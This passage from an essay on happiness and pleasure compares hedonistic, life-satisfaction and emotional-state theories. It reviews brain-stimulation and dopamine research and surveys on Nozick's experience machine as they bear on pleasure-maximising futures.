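Haybron's example of the orgasm is meant to show that intense pleasure can also leave a person unmoved. It answers the suspicion that the cracker seems irrelevant only because the pleasure is so small. He thinks that even a long series of such pleasures may make no difference, because "they flit through consciousness and that's the end of it" (quoted in Heathwood's *Happiness and desire satisfaction*). The Stoic philosopher Epictetus drew a similar distinction for pain. He allowed people to groan about a headache, but not "in the centre of your being".

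Feldman replies that the person eating the cracker is very slightly happier for a few seconds. Heathwood adds that "Did eating the cracker affect how happy you are?" can mean two things. One is whether the cracker made you a happier person, which it clearly did not, but hedonists never said it did. The other is whether you felt any more happiness while you were eating. Even on the second reading, Heathwood ends up agreeing with Haybron. For several weeks, Heathwood had bursts of very intense head pain, each lasting three or four seconds, and he doesn't believe they made him unhappy.

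Heathwood, however, concludes from such cases that we should exclude from happiness only the pleasure people take in their own sensations. Someone waiting for a train is a little happy that it has finally come, even if its arrival gives her no more pleasure than the cracker did.

He also suspects that the rival theories are about different things. The philosopher Wayne Davis observed that "It is warm in Florida" can describe today's weather or the usual climate, and "happy" has a similar ambiguity. If the theories are about different things, hedonists have not made the mistake in step 5. They are describing how someone feels at the time, while Haybron is describing something closer to the person's usual emotional state. Haybron has identified an important condition that a sum of pleasures leaves out, but he has not shown that happiness can't also mean how good someone feels.

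### A man who feels wonderful and has no plans

Imagine a man sedated in a clinic. A drug gives him intense pleasure for as long as he is awake. He makes no plans, and he cannot think clearly enough to judge how his life is going.

On the hedonistic account, the man is happy, perhaps happier than anyone has ever been. If Heathwood is right about pleasure, the man must also want the feeling while he has it, but wanting it takes very little thought, since Heathwood is willing to say that rats have desires.

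On the life-satisfaction account, the man is neither happy nor unhappy, because he has no view of his life. A sleeping woman can be satisfied with her life, since she would say so if someone woke her. The man might also be satisfied with his if the sedation only hides an opinion he still holds. If it has destroyed his ability to hold one, no amount of pleasure will make him happy on this account.

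On Haybron's account, whether the man is happy depends on which feelings the drug produces. If it produces only bodily pleasure, like a massage that never ends, his mood may be no better than before. If he was depressed when he arrived, he could still be depressed while feeling continuous pleasure. But if the drug made him calm, joyful and much less prone to fear, he would have a good part of what Haybron means by happiness, even if he had little energy and nothing to be absorbed in. His happiness might be only the fragile kind if he would sink into misery as soon as the drug ran out.

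The man's sedation is also a problem because, for Haybron, moods are partly ways of responding to how things are going. A robot on low alert could be called relaxed because it is still scanning the warehouse, but a robot that is switched off could not. If the sedation leaves the man unable to respond to anything, it is doubtful that he is in a good emotional condition, however good he feels.

On Heathwood's own theory, being happy about something means wanting it to be so, with some feeling, and believing that it is. If the man has only sensations, he is not happy. But a person can also be happy *that* he is having a pleasant sensation, so one simple thought about his own pleasure might be enough. Skidelsky asks for slightly more in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, arguing that being happy about something involves believing that it is in some way good, while taking pleasure in it does not.

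### Does it matter whether he is happy?

A hedonist about well-being can accept that the sedated man is not happy and still say that he is doing extremely well. Happiness, in this sense, is a state of mind, and how much it is worth is a separate question. Haybron lists Singer and de Lazari-Radek among the philosophers who seem to accept some form of emotional-state theory of happiness, although both are hedonists about well-being. He does not think his argument refutes hedonism about well-being, which he calls "not in fact a nonstarter" because it gives roughly the right answer about most lives. He treats happiness as only one part of well-being, along with success in the things a person values.

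Hedonists can also argue that a good mood is itself a pleasure. Calm feels good for as long as it lasts, and a whole day of it can easily outweigh the pleasure of eating a few crackers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness*, psychologists who take a feelings-based approach to happiness usually call that approach hedonistic, but they normally study moods and emotions rather than bodily pleasures and pains. Maximisers who counted deep moods properly might choose a drug that produced serenity over one that produced only a bodily thrill.

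Haybron would answer that a mood is more than the way it feels. An anxious person, for example, notices threats sooner and enjoys things less. A hedonist can agree and say that this matters because of its effect on later feelings. Heathwood similarly argues, using the proverb about giving someone a fish or teaching them to fish, that a tendency to be happy matters more than any one episode of happiness, but only because of the episodes it brings about.

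Suppose two women have lives that feel exactly the same, and both are always cheerful. One of them would panic easily, but by luck nothing ever triggers it. On Haybron's account, she is less happy than the other woman. A hedonist would say she is no worse off, and it is hard to name anything she has lost that matters nearly as much as a real panic would. Such cases are rare in ordinary life because something eventually triggers the panic. But they could become normal if machines kept everyone's mood high and removed every possible trigger.

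Futures full of pleasure could differ greatly in how much happiness they contain. Except on the hedonistic account of happiness, hedonium might contain none, because a single moment of pleasure, copied endlessly, would involve no tendency to feel one way or another and no view of a life. A high-baseline future would contain much more, because raising people's baseline is close to what Haybron would call improving their mood propensity, and they could also judge their lives good. Mindless bliss might contain a great deal of happiness or almost none, depending on the drug.

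To show that hedonium or mindless bliss would be bad, a critic would still have to show that happiness is worth having apart from the pleasure it contains or leads to, which hedonists deny. Even if the critic succeeded, an engineer could try to supply what was missing with a drug that made people serene and resilient and convinced them that their lives were going very well. Haybron acknowledges that if technology let people thrive emotionally in lives "completely decoupled from reality", happiness might no longer be a good guide to how well they were doing. Anyone who still objects to such a future needs a reason other than a lack of happiness.

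## What happens when pleasure is switched on directly?

Since the 1950s, researchers have stimulated the brains of animals and people with electrodes and drugs, and have seen them seek more. At first this looked like proof that pleasure comes from a few spots in the brain and can easily be switched on with a wire. Later work suggests that many of the electrodes mainly produced an urge to repeat the stimulation, with much less enjoyment than the behaviour implied. The difference matters because a hedonist has no reason to want a world full of people who merely have strong urges.

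### Rats, levers and patient B-19

James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, discovered by accident that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of a table where they had switched on the current. In experiments published in 1954, they put rats in a box with a lever that sent a short burst of current to the brain. When the electrode's tip was in certain regions, above all the septal area deep in the forebrain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped once the experimenters cut the current. The current met no known bodily need, so the natural conclusion was that it felt good, and people began to speak of "pleasure centres".

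Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave a few of his patients buttons that let them stimulate their own brains. The best known is patient B-19, a 24-year-old gay man whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his desire for other men. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, told the BBC that the stimulation made B-19 very sexually aroused and gave him a compulsion to masturbate.

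A man who presses a button every seven seconds for three hours has a strong urge to press it, but that doesn't mean he is enjoying himself. People can check their phones a hundred times a day without much liking what they find.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the enjoyment of a reward "liking" and the urge to get it "wanting". The two usually occur together, so it took researchers a long time to separate them. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that in the 1980s he and most of his colleagues thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had found that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for rewards, as if they no longer enjoyed them.

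Berridge's group tested this by watching rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips and move their mouths in a relaxed rhythm when they taste something sweet, and gape, shake their heads and flail their arms when they taste something bitter. Rats show some of the same reactions, so a researcher can drip sugar water into a rat's mouth and count them, whether or not the rat would have sought out the sugar. Berridge expected dopamine-blocking drugs to weaken the rats' reactions to sweetness, but the drugs did not.

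Two further tests strengthened this result. The researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food, but they still reacted normally when sugar touched their tongues. In other rats, the researchers used an electrode to make the brain release more dopamine. These rats ate voraciously, but their facial expressions didn't suggest that they liked the food any better. So dopamine seems to drive wanting, and animals can still like food without it.

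This helps to explain a puzzle from the 1960s. When experimenters switched on a rat's "reward" electrode without making the rat work for it, the rat often started to eat, drink, mate or look after young. Psychologists at the time thought of hunger as unpleasant and of reward as relief from it, so they would not have expected the same current to reward a rat and make it hungry. The two effects are compatible if the current makes whatever is at hand seem worth pursuing, presumably including the lever. Berridge describes similar reactions in patients with modern implants. When doctors in Germany first turned on one man's electrode, he realised that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went there the next day.

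Unlike rats, people can rate how much they enjoy something. In studies that Berridge reviews, drugs that blocked dopamine made people want food, cocaine and heroin less but left their enjoyment of them about the same. Raising dopamine with the drug L-DOPA did not make people report more pleasure. Some newer Parkinson's drugs act directly on dopamine receptors, and at least 15% of patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex, especially at high doses. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

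Berridge therefore suspects, as Pearce does, that the famous electrodes caused little pleasure. The evidence for this is good for the rats but more mixed for B-19. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, though Heath was not a neutral judge of his own treatment. Sexual arousal can involve both enjoyment and a craving for more, so the electrodes might have produced some of each.

It is also uncertain whether a rat's facial reactions show that it feels pleasure. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge replies that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for rats would be a double standard. But he also thinks that liking, in the sense he measures, can occur without conscious feeling, which is why he puts the word in quotation marks. In one experiment, thirsty people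 saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported mood did not change, but they poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who had seen neutral faces, and they were willing to pay more for it.

A hedonist counts only pleasure that somebody feels, so a technique that doubled a brain's "liking" reactions might add nothing of value if nobody felt them. The match between the rats' reactions and people's own ratings makes this less likely in ordinary cases. But it would be a serious worry if designers tuned a future system to produce as many of these reactions as possible.

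### Turning up the sweetness

Chemicals other than dopamine appear to produce enjoyment. Berridge and his colleagues have found several small brain regions, which they call hedonic hotspots, where tiny injections of certain drugs make rats react two or three times as strongly to sweetness. These drugs include opioids and orexin, a chemical involved in appetite and wakefulness, but not dopamine. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, scaled to brain size, would be about a cubic centimetre in a person. Outside the hotspots, the same drugs often increase wanting without increasing enjoyment.

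Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, added another site, in a region at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. They injected three drugs there in 13 rats, each on a separate day, then ran a weak sugar solution into the rats' mouths and counted tongue movements and paw licks on video. They kept the solution weak because a very sweet one might have produced the strongest possible reaction without any drug. An opioid raised the count to 173% of its level after an inactive injection, orexin to 183%, and muscimol, which quietens nerve cells, to 198%. In other rats, they injected the drugs a millimetre or two further out in the same region. There the opioid cut the count to 61%, and the other two drugs made no clear difference.

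The rats did not lick their paws before the sugar arrived. The drugs made sugar more enjoyable, or at least made the rats react as if it were, but they did not seem to produce pleasure on their own. This gives some support to the idea that the brain adds pleasantness to an experience, and suggests that pleasure may be hard to isolate and produce in large amounts. The evidence for that difficulty is weak, because the test looks for reactions to a taste, and a rat feeling general pleasure might not show them.

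Hotspots are also easily disrupted. Berridge reports that they work as a network and that suppressing one cancels the effect of stimulating another, though wanting may still increase. He suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. It may also be why clumsy interventions so often produce desire.

### Patients who wanted a higher setting

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and more experimentally for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The current sometimes makes patients very happy, and unlike rats, they can describe what it does to them.

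*What's in a "smile?"* describes a patient who smiled on one side of her face and became euphoric whenever doctors stimulated the region around the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Both effects stopped when the current was turned off. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with Parkinson's disease who became ecstatic as soon as his doctors added one more electrode contact to the stimulation. He paced, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as though conducting an orchestra. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower is better, fell from 51 to −4, then rose to 46 when the doctors restored his usual settings.

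The most discussed case is that of a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder, which his neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, and two colleagues published in 2012. The science writer Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. The man already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens and had come to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him each time to rate his well-being and his anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. According to Frank, he answered as follows:

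| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety was nearly as bad as at 1 volt. The two men settled on 3 volts, which would also save the battery. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for natural swings in mood. The man gave in, returned for a few check-ups and then stopped coming.

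His ratings are better evidence of pleasure than a rat's lever presses because he was describing how he felt. But they come from one anxious man in a short session, and nobody knows whether a month at 4 volts would have felt like the first few minutes. His request for more is harder to interpret. He may have asked because he had enjoyed being at 10 out of 10 and wanted to feel that way again, but the nucleus accumbens is also involved in wanting, so the stimulation itself could have helped produce the request.

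It is also unclear how much of his 10 was relief. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for severe depression, told Frank that she brings her patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them. She thinks depression is an active mental pain, and that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with patients who demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who does stimulate it, thinks the core of depression is the inability to feel pleasure. He says he has never seen hypomania, a milder form of mania, in the patients he treats this way, and that too much current gives them at worst a tingling like that from too much coffee. Jon Nelson, who has an implant for depression, sounds closer to Mayberg. In Science News' *Brain implants don't change a person's sense of self. Hear why*, he says the device has made him "disease-free" and left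 his ordinary emotions in place.

For a hedonist, relief from misery counts as much as added pleasure. But relief can only raise people to a neutral state, and a pleasure-maximising future depends on how far above it they can go. We cannot learn much about that from patients with severe mental illness.

A patient's feelings can depend closely on an electric current. New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) broadcast a session in which a patient called Megan felt better at a higher setting, but her doctor decided to lower it slightly for fear of making her manic. She burst into tears and begged him not to. The device had briefly switched off while he was changing the settings. Knowing that he meant to turn it down may have upset her, but she also seems to have felt the interruption before he told her about it.

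Frank also recounts a case from 1986 in which the patient controlled the current. Surgeons had given a middle-aged American woman with unbearable chronic pain an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, and a device to adjust the stimulation. She found it erotic, and best when she turned it nearly to full power and pressed the button repeatedly. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash and spent whole days stimulating herself. Several times the stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm. By the time her family pushed her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

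People stop eating or talking partly because they have had enough. In *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) describe pleasure as a cycle in which wanting leads to enjoyment and enjoyment to satiety. They cautiously suggest that some drugs and some brain stimulation may have little or no satiety phase because they act so directly on the dopamine system. That would fit the woman's pressing the button for days, and it would mean that we can't tell how much she enjoyed it from how long she kept going.

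### Was the happy patient better off?

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a newspaper about a young woman whose OCD did not improve with stimulation. But at one setting she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave it there. Denys switched the device off because he saw his job as relieving her symptoms, not trading in happiness.

In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) does not think the goals of medicine settle the matter, since doctors already care about their patients' quality of life. She asks whether the woman was better off. A hedonist would say she was, at least while the feeling lasted. Schermer doubts it, because the woman's happiness had a cause but no reason. If her compulsions still kept her from working or having close relationships, her life had not improved in a way that gave her a reason to be happy.

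But Schermer also thinks that judging the woman's life from outside gives too little weight to her own view of it. She therefore turns to the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that people do well if they are satisfied with their lives, know the relevant facts and judge by their own values. Schermer expects that an informed patient would probably see her happy mood as an illusion if she still had her compulsions. If the patient still judged her life better with the current on, Schermer would accept that it was better. She allows that artificial happiness may sometimes be preferable to realistic misery.

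Schermer's prediction about what an informed patient would say seems too confident. The woman asked Denys to keep the settings, so she knew they were making her happy, and she almost certainly noticed her own compulsions. Schermer considers whether the current distorted the woman's judgement, but she does not think a change of mood alone makes someone incompetent to decide. She also suggests that the compulsions may have bothered the woman less. If so, the woman was a little like patients on morphine who still feel pain but no longer mind it. Part of what made the disorder bad for her had gone, even though she still had the symptoms.

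### Tolerance and withdrawal

Heroin and morphine act on the same type of receptor as the opioid that Murata and Berridge gave their rats, so they probably produce pleasure as well as wanting. But the pleasure fades with repeated use, because the receptors become less responsive and the cells make other adjustments that counteract the drug. A person who has developed this tolerance needs a larger dose to feel the same effect. If the person then stops taking the drug, the adjustments continue for a while with nothing to counteract. The resulting withdrawal brings anxiety, misery, aches and sweating. Many of its symptoms are the opposite of the drug's effects, such as diarrhoea instead of constipation.

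In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that strong feelings in general behave like this. In their opponent-process model, an event or a drug triggers a first reaction, *a*, which lasts about as long as its cause. That reaction triggers an opposing one, *b*, which builds up slowly and outlasts it. What the person feels is the difference between them:

*feeling = a − b*

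With repetition, *a* stays about the same, but *b* starts sooner, grows stronger and takes longer to fade. Suppose a first dose of a drug has an *a* of 10 and a *b* of 2. The user feels +8 at the height of the dose and −2 for a while afterwards. After months of use, *b* may have risen to 9, so the user feels only +1 at the height of the same dose and −9 afterwards. With a long enough break, *b* weakens again. The model also applies to feelings that start out unpleasant. Novice parachutists are terrified and then relieved, while experienced ones feel less fear and longer elation after landing.

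If every strong pleasure works this way, constant bliss will be hard to produce. Larger doses would raise *a* for a time but also provoke a stronger *b*, and an interruption in the supply would feel terrible. In ordinary life, people's feelings also tend to fade after good and bad events, though perhaps for other reasons.

Berridge criticises the model as an explanation of addiction. If people took drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, they should not relapse once it was over, yet many relapse long afterwards. He and his colleague Terry Robinson explain this by sensitisation, a lasting change in which the dopamine system becomes over-reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. Sensitisation can occur in many of the same cells as tolerance, which often hides it while a person keeps taking the drug. After the person stops, sensitisation and the craving it causes grow over several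 weeks and can last for years.

This criticism concerns why people go back to drugs. It doesn't address whether the pleasure fades, which it clearly does with opioids. Together, tolerance and sensitisation can make someone want a drug more and more while enjoying it less and less. A whole population in that condition might look like a success from outside, because everyone would be eager for the next dose.

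### What a better technique could change

None of this shows that intense, lasting pleasure would be bad. If the current made Olds and Milner's rats press the lever without enjoying it, the rats were doing badly by a hedonist's standard, and the experiment counts against the electrode. The woman with the thalamic electrode may have felt a good deal of pleasure, but a hedonist can also count her damaged health, her family's distress and the other pleasures she missed against it. A method that people could use without neglecting everything else would avoid most of those harms.

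Research on hotspots gives some reason to think a better method is possible. If the brain produces liking and wanting through partly separate systems, a future technique might increase liking without increasing the urge for more. It would have to reach several tiny regions at once, and it might also have to give people something to enjoy. It would also have to keep working, which Murata and Berridge could not test because each site tolerates only a few injections before the tissue reacts and the drugs lose their effect.

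Opioid tolerance arises in particular receptors and cells, and engineers might find a way around it. Solomon and Corbit's model poses a harder problem, because in it the strength of a feeling drives the opposing reaction, whatever produced the feeling. If they are right, a new drug or a better electrode would not be enough. Someone would have to weaken the opposing reaction itself, and nobody knows what else that would disturb. Even so, the reaction would be a feature of brains that evolved. Nothing in the idea of pleasure requires it to wear off, so a designer of hedonium could leave the opposing reaction out.

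The German patient's experience at 5 volts doesn't show that pleasure has a natural limit either. He called the feeling fantastic, but anxiety and a sense of losing control spoiled it. The stronger current may have reached neighbouring circuits, or ecstasy may frighten a man who has been anxious for years. There could also be a highest bearable level of pleasure that varies from person to person.

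If a technique raised liking, we would still have to decide what to do about wanting. The rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar as much as ever, but they would have starved beside it if nobody had fed them. People in their condition would need machines to keep them alive, as the people in mindless bliss do. But the rats lost their appetite because researchers destroyed their dopamine, and nothing in these experiments suggests that enjoying food more would stop people from wanting it or getting it for themselves.

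## Do people want constant pleasure?

The German patient who asked his doctor for a higher setting wanted to be only a "little happier". Researchers have asked thousands of people without brain electrodes how much pleasure or happiness they would ideally have, or described an imaginary machine or pill and asked whether they would use it. Most people turn down the most extreme offers, but many accept milder ones. Changing the scenario can raise the share who accept from a small minority to a majority.

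### How much pleasure people would choose

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people would take as much as possible of any good thing if nothing stopped them. The study surveyed 2,392 people in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. Each person chose an ideal level of pleasure on a scale from 0 ("absolutely no pleasure") to 100 ("continuous pleasure"). They did the same for happiness, where 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and for health, freedom and self-esteem.

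The average ideal across these five qualities was between 73 and 81 in every place. Fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness, but more than a third chose it for health, so people were willing to use the top of the scale when they wanted the maximum.

A second survey, in 27 countries, gave similar results. Most national averages were between 70 and 80, with South Korea lowest at 64 and Mexico highest at 84. Hornsey and colleagues report 6,239 participants in their abstract but 5,650 in the text of the accepted manuscript, after excluding people who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check. They reached the same conclusions with the inattentive people included, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

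The researchers expected people to have lower ideals for pleasure in "holistic" cultures, their term for those most influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. According to these traditions, good and bad experiences depend on each other and keep replacing each other, so aiming for only the good ones may seem futile. In the second survey, people in holistic cultures did have lower ideals, averaging about 72 compared with 78 elsewhere. But culture explained only about 2% of the variation in how much pleasure people wanted. In both groups, the typical person wanted a lot of pleasure, with some gaps.

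Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed two large studies covering 61 countries. They conclude that societies whose members aim for the greatest possible happiness tend to be WEIRD (Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic), and they warn against basing policy elsewhere on the same aim. They quote a Japanese adult who, when a researcher asked whether he was happy, said he had "never thought about such a thing".

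However, the two studies that Krys and colleagues used measured ideal life satisfaction, not ideal pleasure. An artist might want to be completely satisfied with her life while still expecting it to include a good deal of pain. This may be one reason the pattern differs in Hornsey's second survey, where Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia had the highest ideals, and Germany and Sweden were below average.

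Both sets of results depend on how people use rating scales. In some countries people avoid the ends of a scale whatever the question, which could make their ideals look more moderate than they are. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist Asian countries but not holistic ones, had some of the highest ideals. They also found little difference between holistic and other cultures when people rated the ideal society. And people in holistic cultures chose shorter ideal lifespans and lower ideal IQs, questions they answered by writing in a number rather than using a rating scale. These points defend the cultural difference well, though the gap in IQ nearly disappeared in the second survey.

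A choice of 75 for pleasure is harder to interpret, because the label "continuous" describes how often a person feels pleasure, not how strong it is. Someone who wanted mild enjoyment at every waking moment should have chosen 100, while someone who wanted ecstasy every evening after an ordinary day might have chosen 40. So the surveys are better evidence about whether people want unbroken pleasure than about whether they want intense pleasure.

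Some people may also have chosen 75 because they thought it would feel best. People who believe that pleasure fades without contrast will expect a life with some gaps in the pleasure to be more enjoyable than one without any. A hedonist could share their aim of having the most enjoyable life and disagree only about whether the gaps help.

Others may have been thinking of side effects. At present, a person who feels wonderful all the time is probably manic or on drugs, and the researchers didn't tell participants to assume that they would stay healthy and alert. Another part of Hornsey's survey suggests how much such an assumption can matter. When the researchers asked people how long they would like to live if they aged at the normal rate, the median answer in the first survey was 90 years. When they added a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose by a third, to 120.

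Nobody asked the matching question about pleasure, which is how much people would want if they could feel it continuously and still think, work and notice danger. Their ideal level would probably rise, but perhaps not to 100. Even with eternal youth, only 29% wanted to live forever. When people could choose any IQ, the average choice was about 123, which is bright but not exceptional. People seem to have imagined only an improved version of an ordinary human life.

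### Nozick's offer

People who name an ideal number do not have to give anything up for it. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a more definite choice. It imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you need not stay out to look after them.

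In a 1989 version, Nozick made the choice permanent. He also clarified that he was not asking whether the machine was better than a life of torture. He wanted to know whether a life in it would be the best possible life, or tied for best. His argument against hedonism goes roughly as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, how well a life goes for someone depends only on how it feels from the inside.
2. Life in the machine could feel better than almost any real life.
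3. So if hedonism is true, almost everyone would be better off in the machine.
4. Most people would not plug in, even if they ignored their duties to others and trusted the machine to work.
5. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to how well their lives go.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

Nozick thought that life in the experience machine would lack contact with reality, including really doing things and being a certain kind of person. For decades most philosophers found the argument decisive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions that the philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who wrote that the argument refutes hedonism or similar theories.

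A customer could programme Nozick's experience machine for constant pleasure, but also for a life with setbacks and funerals. Nozick discussed constant happiness separately, and doubted that we want joyful moments "constantly". We also want to be moved by a tragedy or to understand something deeply, and these experiences do not feel cheerful in the way a happy mood does. A person could therefore accept the machine and refuse constant pleasure. Someone who refuses the machine could still welcome a high-baseline future, because it would not cut her off from the world.

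### How many people refuse

Nozick relied on his readers to agree that they would not plug into the experience machine. Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 thought experiment to first-year marketing and philosophy students. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that 66 of 79 students (about 84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version and found that 71% refused to plug in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

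The students' reasons for refusing make the result less impressive. About a third of those who refused gave Weijers a reason that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. A hedonist could share this sensible worry, since it is about displeasure. Some students said they had responsibilities to others, but people can have such responsibilities and still be better off inside the machine.

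In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found evidence that philosophers are no more careful than laypeople when they respond to the experience machine story. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople ignored part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the story.

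Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. People are used to taking pills, which may explain part of the rise. But the pill also changes what they would give up, because it makes them feel much better while they still see the world as it is, rather as a stimulant might. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the pill as a different thought experiment, in which people choose between pleasure and feelings that suit their circumstances.

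That difference makes the result more useful for judging pleasure-maximising futures. The pill is closer to a high-baseline future than to a tank, and about half of the people who considered it said they would take it. The other half refused, so losing touch with the world cannot be the only thing that puts people off.

Kimberley Inglis, whose study the encyclopedia also describes, asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives them a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve".

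Of these surveys, hers comes closest to asking directly about a pleasure-maximising future, and the great majority of participants answered no. Some may have imagined being bored, which the story rules out, or felt disgust at heroin addicts. She also asked participants to judge the whole world, so they could have answered no while believing that the users themselves would be doing very well. The 5.3% is not directly comparable with the 53% who chose the pill, because the two studies differed in what was offered, who took part and what participants were asked. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. People appear much more willing to accept great pleasure alongside the rest of their lives than as a replacement for it.

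### Waking up in the machine

Nozick asked people to leave the life they had, so status quo bias could produce refusals even among people who did not care about reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with a study of American electricity customers. One group had a reliable but expensive supply, and the other had a cheaper supply that failed more often. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% in each group preferred the one they already had. Only 6% in each group wanted what the other group had. The groups may have had different needs, but people also favored what they already had in many other experiments, including the one with the coffee mugs.

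The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. The test is to change which option is the current one and see whether people change their minds. Adam Kolber had already suggested doing this with Nozick's machine in 1994, by asking people whether they would leave it if they were already inside.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a stranger coming to their door. The stranger explains that their brain has been connected to an experience machine by mistake, and that everything they remember came from a computer program. They can return to their real life, or they can stay and have their memory of the conversation erased.

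The best-known result is that only 13% chose reality. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this figure appears as the result of the reversed experiment, with no further details. But it comes from a version in which real life was a prison sentence, and Weijers gives the underlying numbers as three students out of 24. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results of two other versions, and Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, describes a fourth, in which 59% chose to stay. Together the results look like this:

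| What De Brigard told students about their real life | Share who chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 41% |

The prison version reveals little about whether people value reality, since someone who valued it highly might still not want to spend life in a cell to have it. Nozick had excluded comparisons with terrible alternatives for this reason. If people cared greatly about reality, nearly everyone in the Monaco version should have left the machine for a life that was both real and luxurious, but half stayed. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

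The samples are too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Each of the first three versions had 24 participants, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. With a sample that size, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%.

De Brigard's results are also compatible with people caring about reality. Of the 24 students who were told nothing about their real life, 13 chose to leave, although leaving meant change and risk and they had no promise of feeling better. Some may have been curious, but others presumably wanted their lives to be real.

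The results also do not support the view that people want as much pleasure as possible. Half of the students turned down the millionaire's life in Monaco, even though it sounds more enjoyable than a student's. Status quo bias is a reason to distrust people's refusal to enter the machine, but it is not evidence that they secretly want bliss.

### Losing people as well as a world

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011 because their samples were small and because leaving the machine differs from entering it. A student who returns to Monaco loses every friend and relative she remembers. In Nozick's story the effect on relationships is less clear, since the machine can supply convincing versions of the people you love. Students who stayed in De Brigard's machine may therefore have wanted to keep particular people rather than whatever life they already had.

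In Smith's test, which stressed that people who left would have to start their lives anew, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version. Smith recruited people in two countries and from a wider range of backgrounds, so the reluctance to leave was not limited to De Brigard's students. The larger share who stayed suggests that the loss of relationships explains part of this reluctance. Weijers accepts this but thinks status quo bias still had a real influence.

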